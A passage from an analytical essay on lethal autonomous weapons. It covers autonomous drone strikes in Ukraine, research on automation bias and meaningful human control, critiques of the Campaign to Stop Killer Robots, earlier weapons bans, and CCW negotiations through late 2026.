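On these accounts, nobody was in or on the loop once the drones were on their own, because nobody had a link to watch or stop them. People still chose the area and launched the weapons. This leaves them only the more distant role that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "over the loop", which means setting objectives and reviewing overall results.

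The Zaporizhzhia case is also awkward for Hynek and Solovyeva's definition. The drone's software was looking for propane tanks, so it did not "select" a human target, and the weapon falls outside their category even though it killed three people. The weapon easily fits the Pentagon's wording. The Ukrainian test comes closer to their definition if the software did pick out soldiers, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

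Such attacks still appear rare. Meduza reports both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator has already chosen. Both are trying to go further. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

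### How well people supervise

Most military AI still leaves the decision to a person, so the quality of that person's judgment matters. Automation bias can lead an operator to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, cites earlier research that people who monitor automated systems lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that attention fades when a system is usually right. It suggests limiting a machine's speed or scope to what people can supervise, though an army that bought the machine for its speed may be unwilling to accept such limits.

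The evidence is mixed on how common automation bias is. Of the studies collected for *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Lack of motivation may therefore explain part of the effect, which would be reassuring for armed forces.

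In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The cadets identified a target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, the cadets were less prone both to automation bias and to its opposite, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

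The second error can be just as deadly. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

The West Point result is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and they faced no enemy and no queue of further targets. Real targeting is much faster and busier. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. Kahn and colleagues also cite research finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy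 varies. If that holds in combat, better software could make operators less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

A person's presence in the loop is therefore a weak test of control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding test of "meaningful human control" with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires that the behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Both conditions may fail when an officer approves suggestions without reading them, but they might hold for a well-understood weapon launched into an empty, closed area, even if nobody watches it.

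The Zaporizhzhia drone does badly on tracking because it could not adjust when a building stood between it and its target. Tracing depends on whether the people who launched it knew about that weakness, which nobody outside the Russian forces has established. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators. Ukrainian experts learned as much as they did because some of the Zaporizhzhia drones failed to explode and the computer they examined was not encrypted.

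## The campaign for a ban and the politics of regulation

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots aims to prevent weapons like the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. Ten years after its founding, it had almost two hundred member organisations and the support of thousands of experts and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates, but no treaty banned autonomous weapons or regulated them specifically. In their 2023 article, Solovyeva and Hynek argue that this support produced little law because the campaign, in making the weapons frightening, also made them hard to define, and governments opposed to a ban took advantage of this.

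### Securitization and over-securitization

The term "securitization" comes from Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, leading members of the Copenhagen School of security studies. It means presenting an issue as an existential threat that requires emergency measures. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts those measures as justified. Buzan and Wæver did not think anyone could check such a claim against an objective measure of danger, because no theory of security has supplied one.

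Solovyeva and Hynek measure exaggeration against expert debate. In their definition, actors over-securitize an issue when they "choose to manipulate knowledge about the problem" so that it seems far more urgent and important than an expert debate would suggest. Solovyeva and Hynek add that the process is not always intentional, which fits poorly with "choose to manipulate".

Hynek and Solovyeva object to the campaign's method, but they write that they do not dispute the case for banning lethal machine autonomy or question its ethical goals. They also admit that the campaign faced a dilemma, because it would have lost its sense of urgency if it had given a balanced account of the weapons' advantages and drawbacks.

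### Hybridization

Solovyeva and Hynek attribute over-securitization partly to "hybridization". As more kinds of people join a campaign, members of its audience become speakers too, and the original campaigners lose control of the message.

*Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of how far the campaign went. In 2015, more than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called such machines "morally repugnant", and the European Parliament urged negotiations. By the end of 2019, 29 governments had called for a ban, and China had supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing or producing them. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign, even publicised children's votes against killer robots.

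These supporters contradicted each other on basic points:

- Human Rights Watch defined killer robots broadly enough to include weapons that attack only objects, while Amnesty International's definition required human targets.
- The Dutch peace organisation PAX stated that killer robots did not yet exist, while another group campaigning for a ban said that they were "already here".
- The BBC described a call to ban weapons controlled by AI, while the Red Cross noted that autonomous weapons do not necessarily contain any.

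Governments used the confusion. Russia told the CCW's expert group in 2017 that the lack of working samples was the main problem in the discussion. China said in 2018 that the weapons had no clear, agreed definition and that many countries doubted they existed.

The contradictions are real, but the campaign did not cause all of them. Governments disagreed just as widely, and activists' enthusiasm did not produce Britain's very strict definition of 2017. Solovyeva and Hynek's treatment of scientists is also close to circular. They use expert opinion to judge whether claims are exaggerated, but they treat a letter of alarm signed by thousands of experts as evidence that the signatories have become advocates and lost their impartiality. By that reasoning, hardly any amount of expert support could show that the alarm was justified.

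### Grafting

The other cause is "grafting", the political scientist Richard Price's term for the way campaigners attach a new norm to one that people already accept. Grafting helped opponents of landmines, who drew on the taboo against chemical weapons. But Solovyeva and Hynek think it harmed the campaign against autonomous weapons because the campaign and its supporters attached the issue to too many things.

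Science fiction is Solovyeva and Hynek's main example of grafting. They call this kind "diagonal" because it connects weapons law to popular culture rather than to another area of law. News outlets, for example, illustrated their reports with humanoid robots like those in *The Terminator*. In 2020 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, turned the imagery against the campaign. He asked who would not oppose "killer robots" if the term meant Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the film, but denied that the world was heading that way.

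Campaigners had tried to discourage comparisons with the Terminator. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said at the campaign's launch in 2013 that killer robots were not self-willed Terminators. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, asked journalists to stop using the image but said he had "failed miserably". Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge these efforts and blame the media for much of the distortion, but the campaigners themselves chose the name "killer robots", which invited such images.

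Supporters of a ban also connected the weapons to wider fears about AI. Opponents could easily reply by pointing to AI's many popular uses. In 2018 the United States cited driverless cars and better medical diagnosis, then argued that automated targeting could also spare civilians. China warned against prejudging a technology that had advanced human progress.

Campaigners also called the ban a feminist issue and warned that gender or racial bias in training data might lead software to misjudge who was a fighter. Solovyeva and Hynek answer that algorithmic bias comes from human decisions and that AI might reduce it. This reply is weak because a civilian whom a biased weapon mistakes for a fighter is in the same danger whether the fault began with a programmer or a machine.

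Solovyeva and Hynek have a better case against comparing autonomous weapons to weapons of mass destruction. Ninety health professionals made the comparison in an open letter, and the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* dramatised it with swarms of small killer drones. A swarm could perhaps kill on that scale, but most of the weapons under discussion, such as sentry guns, could not. Solovyeva and Hynek add that armed forces see many advantages in actually using autonomous weapons, whereas the claimed benefit of nuclear weapons is deterrence.

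### Earlier weapons bans

Campaigners often cite three earlier successes. Solovyeva and Hynek reply that strong stigma worked in those cases because people could easily understand the weapons and the harm they caused, and that each ban took much less than a decade. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, examine the laser and landmine cases in more detail and also discuss cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

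| Weapon | Where states agreed on the ban | What its opponents emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Inside the CCW, in 1995 | Permanent blindness, an injury that people can readily imagine |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Outside the CCW, in 1997, after talks there had failed | Mines cannot tell a civilian from a soldier |
| Cluster munitions | Outside the CCW, in 2008, after talks there had failed | Unexploded bomblets act as "de facto landmines" |

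The laser ban is the closest parallel, because states adopted it before the weapons were common on the battlefield. Part of its history supports Solovyeva and Hynek. In the 1970s diplomats discussed lasers among "future weapons", and according to Rosert and Sauer this label made them seem less urgent than napalm. Progress came later, once lasers had become a separate topic and some versions existed. The ICRC then worked mainly by giving governments expert advice, without mobilising the public or shaming anyone.

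The same history also shows that frightening language can work. Opponents of the lasers described exploding eyeballs, lifelong disability and social isolation, and could point to a particular injury that the weapon would cause. But an autonomous weapon may kill with an ordinary bullet or bomb, so its opponents have to object to how it chooses the target.

Solovyeva and Hynek conclude that a less ambitious approach may suit such a complicated category better. They suggest that experts debate within an institution and aim for a "lowest common denominator", the most that all the parties can accept. They do not specify what it should contain. The value of their advice depends on that detail, because the parties could all accept a rule that bans nothing anyone wants to build, which would protect nobody.

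### Four kinds of power

Chapter 6 moves from the campaign's language to power over regulation. In *Operations of Power in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Hynek and Solovyeva use a "power-analytical approach" to study the emerging rules.

Hynek and Solovyeva developed this approach in *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament* (2020), which defines a security regime as the norms, political structures and actors through which power is used to regulate an area of security. A regime is broader than a treaty, so people can exercise power over autonomous weapons even while negotiations are stuck.

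The article uses Barnett and Duvall's division of power into four kinds. Each kind appears in the dispute, though most of the examples below come from other accounts and later events.

States have the most *compulsory power*, or direct influence, because they can order weapons. Campaigners can publicly shame a government, and scientists and companies can withhold their work. Since 2018, 247 organisations and 3,253 individuals have pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons.

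The CCW's consensus rule gives every party *institutional power* in the form of a veto. Campaigners attend only as observers, without a vote, and even their rights as observers can be contested. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over these rights disrupted the opening of the latest review conference. Scientists outside government have no vote either, so they depend on delegations that will listen to them.

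*Structural power*, which comes from an actor's position, helps explain who opposes a ban. As Solovyeva and Hynek note, resistance comes mainly from countries that lead in the relevant technology. A country that expects only to face these weapons has less to lose from a ban. Campaigners need friendly governments to introduce their proposals. Scientists who depend on defence funding have more to lose by signing a pledge than those who don't.

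Campaigners have been most successful in using *productive power*, the influence of shared knowledge and language. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously agree that civil society brought autonomous weapons into the UN's arms-control discussions. Scientists lend the cause their authority, but Solovyeva and Hynek think they lose some of it by doing so. States compete by proposing their own definitions. In 2018 Russia proposed defining fully autonomous weapons as those that work "without any participation of an operator", which would exclude any weapon that a person has to switch on.

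This analysis is a problem for chapter 5's over-securitization argument, which concerns productive power almost entirely, that is, who described the weapons and how well. If one government can use its institutional power to block a treaty, the treaty could fail however well the campaign described the weapons.

### Testing the explanation

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and a campaign to ban them, and half about "killer robots" or "lethal robots" and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The wording made almost no difference. Majorities in both groups opposed the weapons and supported a ban campaign, and nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed.

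Carpenter concluded that the campaign was channelling an existing fear rather than creating one. A reader of the blog suggested that the comic-book name might instead make people take the issue less seriously, and Carpenter replied that the survey showed no effect in that direction either. With 500 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. It also tested only the name, and both groups had grown up with the same films, so it cannot show how decades of robot imagery had already affected their opinions.

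More importantly, the survey measured public opinion, while Solovyeva and Hynek want to explain the behaviour of states. An American official can use the Terminator as a debating point even if no voter finds the campaign's name ridiculous. But officials' use of an argument does not show that it caused their position. Ford could have made the same joke, and China the same complaint about definitions, if both governments had already decided to keep their options open.

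Rosert and Sauer agree with part of Solovyeva and Hynek's diagnosis. Writing three years earlier, they argued that the campaign had copied its predecessors even though autonomy is more abstract than a landmine and less clearly breaks humanitarian law. Better software might one day distinguish civilians from soldiers, which would undermine the campaign's main legal argument. However, they did not recommend less emotion, and held that effective campaigns need a message that is simple, concrete and emotional. They proposed three changes:

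- Campaigners should argue that letting machines kill violates human dignity, an objection that better software would not remove.
- They should seek a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.
- They should contest the CCW's consensus principle and lobby for majority voting.

Rosert and Sauer's duty of human control would spare negotiators from settling exactly which machines are killer robots, but they would still have to decide how much control is enough. Majority voting is harder to obtain, since states that benefit from a veto have little reason to give it up.

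The third proposal points to a simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty. CCW talks also failed on landmines and cluster munitions, although both were familiar weapons with well-documented victims and no Terminator problem. Supporters of those bans succeeded by moving to separate negotiations, where states could decide by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Blinding lasers were different because the major powers were less opposed to a ban. According to Rosert and Sauer, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1989 to refrain from dangerous military activities, including the use of such lasers.

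Great-power opposition and the consensus rule thus together account for all three earlier cases and the current one. The over-securitization explanation assumes that the landmine campaign succeeded where the campaign against autonomous weapons failed, but the landmine campaign did not succeed in the CCW either. The two explanations can both be partly true. Poor arguments may have made it easier for the major powers to resist a ban, even if they would have resisted anyway.

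### Negotiations up to December 2026

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has been far more favourable to the campaign. It adopted resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, and resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3 a year later. Russia voted against both. The resolutions are not binding and did not open treaty negotiations, but the votes show that most governments took the issue seriously despite the imagery.

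The CCW expert group finished its report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down and attributes this to gradual cuts by the two countries. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but his account of the November review conference gives the successive wordings in unusual detail.

At first, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to JURIST, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules. Løvold reports that by Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand. Treaty supporters then gave up the presumption that the result would be a protocol.

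At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The resulting two-year mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. These accounts could both be true if Russia was the last to hold out and the United States also wanted a weaker text. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

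Solovyeva and Hynek were right that the campaign would not win a quick ban. In 2023 they wrote that the strategy that had worked for earlier weapons "will not work with AWS", and nearly four years later it still has not worked. The conference also ended with roughly the outcome they had advised the campaign to seek, with an expert group looking for something every party can accept. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

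The way states reached that point supports Solovyeva and Hynek's argument less well. The expert group had already agreed on a definition in 2026, which reduced the obstacle they emphasised most, but Russia and the United States still resisted. The two states' stated reasons concerned the need for binding law, not films. By then the campaign's message had also become more precise and focused on human control over force, much as Rosert and Sauer had advised. The ICRC, which regretted the outcome, also asked for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

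Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them are parties to the CCW, they make up about 77% of its 128 members, more than the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority. Some states that were open to negotiations might not have voted for them, but the proposal would have had a good chance under the rules that produced the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. This suggests that the campaign persuaded most governments but failed to persuade a few powerful ones.

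The expert debate has also tested Solovyeva and Hynek's advice. It has gone on for years inside an institution and under a consensus rule, and Løvold criticizes its latest product as a "non-binding lowest-common-denominator outcome". The group could still draft something useful by 2028, but a state that wants no binding rules can keep weakening the outcome.

An understanding between the United States and China fits the advice in *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* better. In November 2026 Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said the two countries' leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The principle is modest enough for two rivals to accept, and they agreed on it outside the CCW without using the term "killer robot". But no written statement released after the talks included it, and "involved" could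 describe an officer who approves a computer's targets without reading them.

Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. That would help to separate the two explanations, because the campaign would keep its name and imagery but no government would have a veto. If the supporters then agreed on a treaty quickly, the consensus rule would look like the main obstacle. If they still could not agree on which weapons to cover, Solovyeva and Hynek's argument about complexity would look much stronger.
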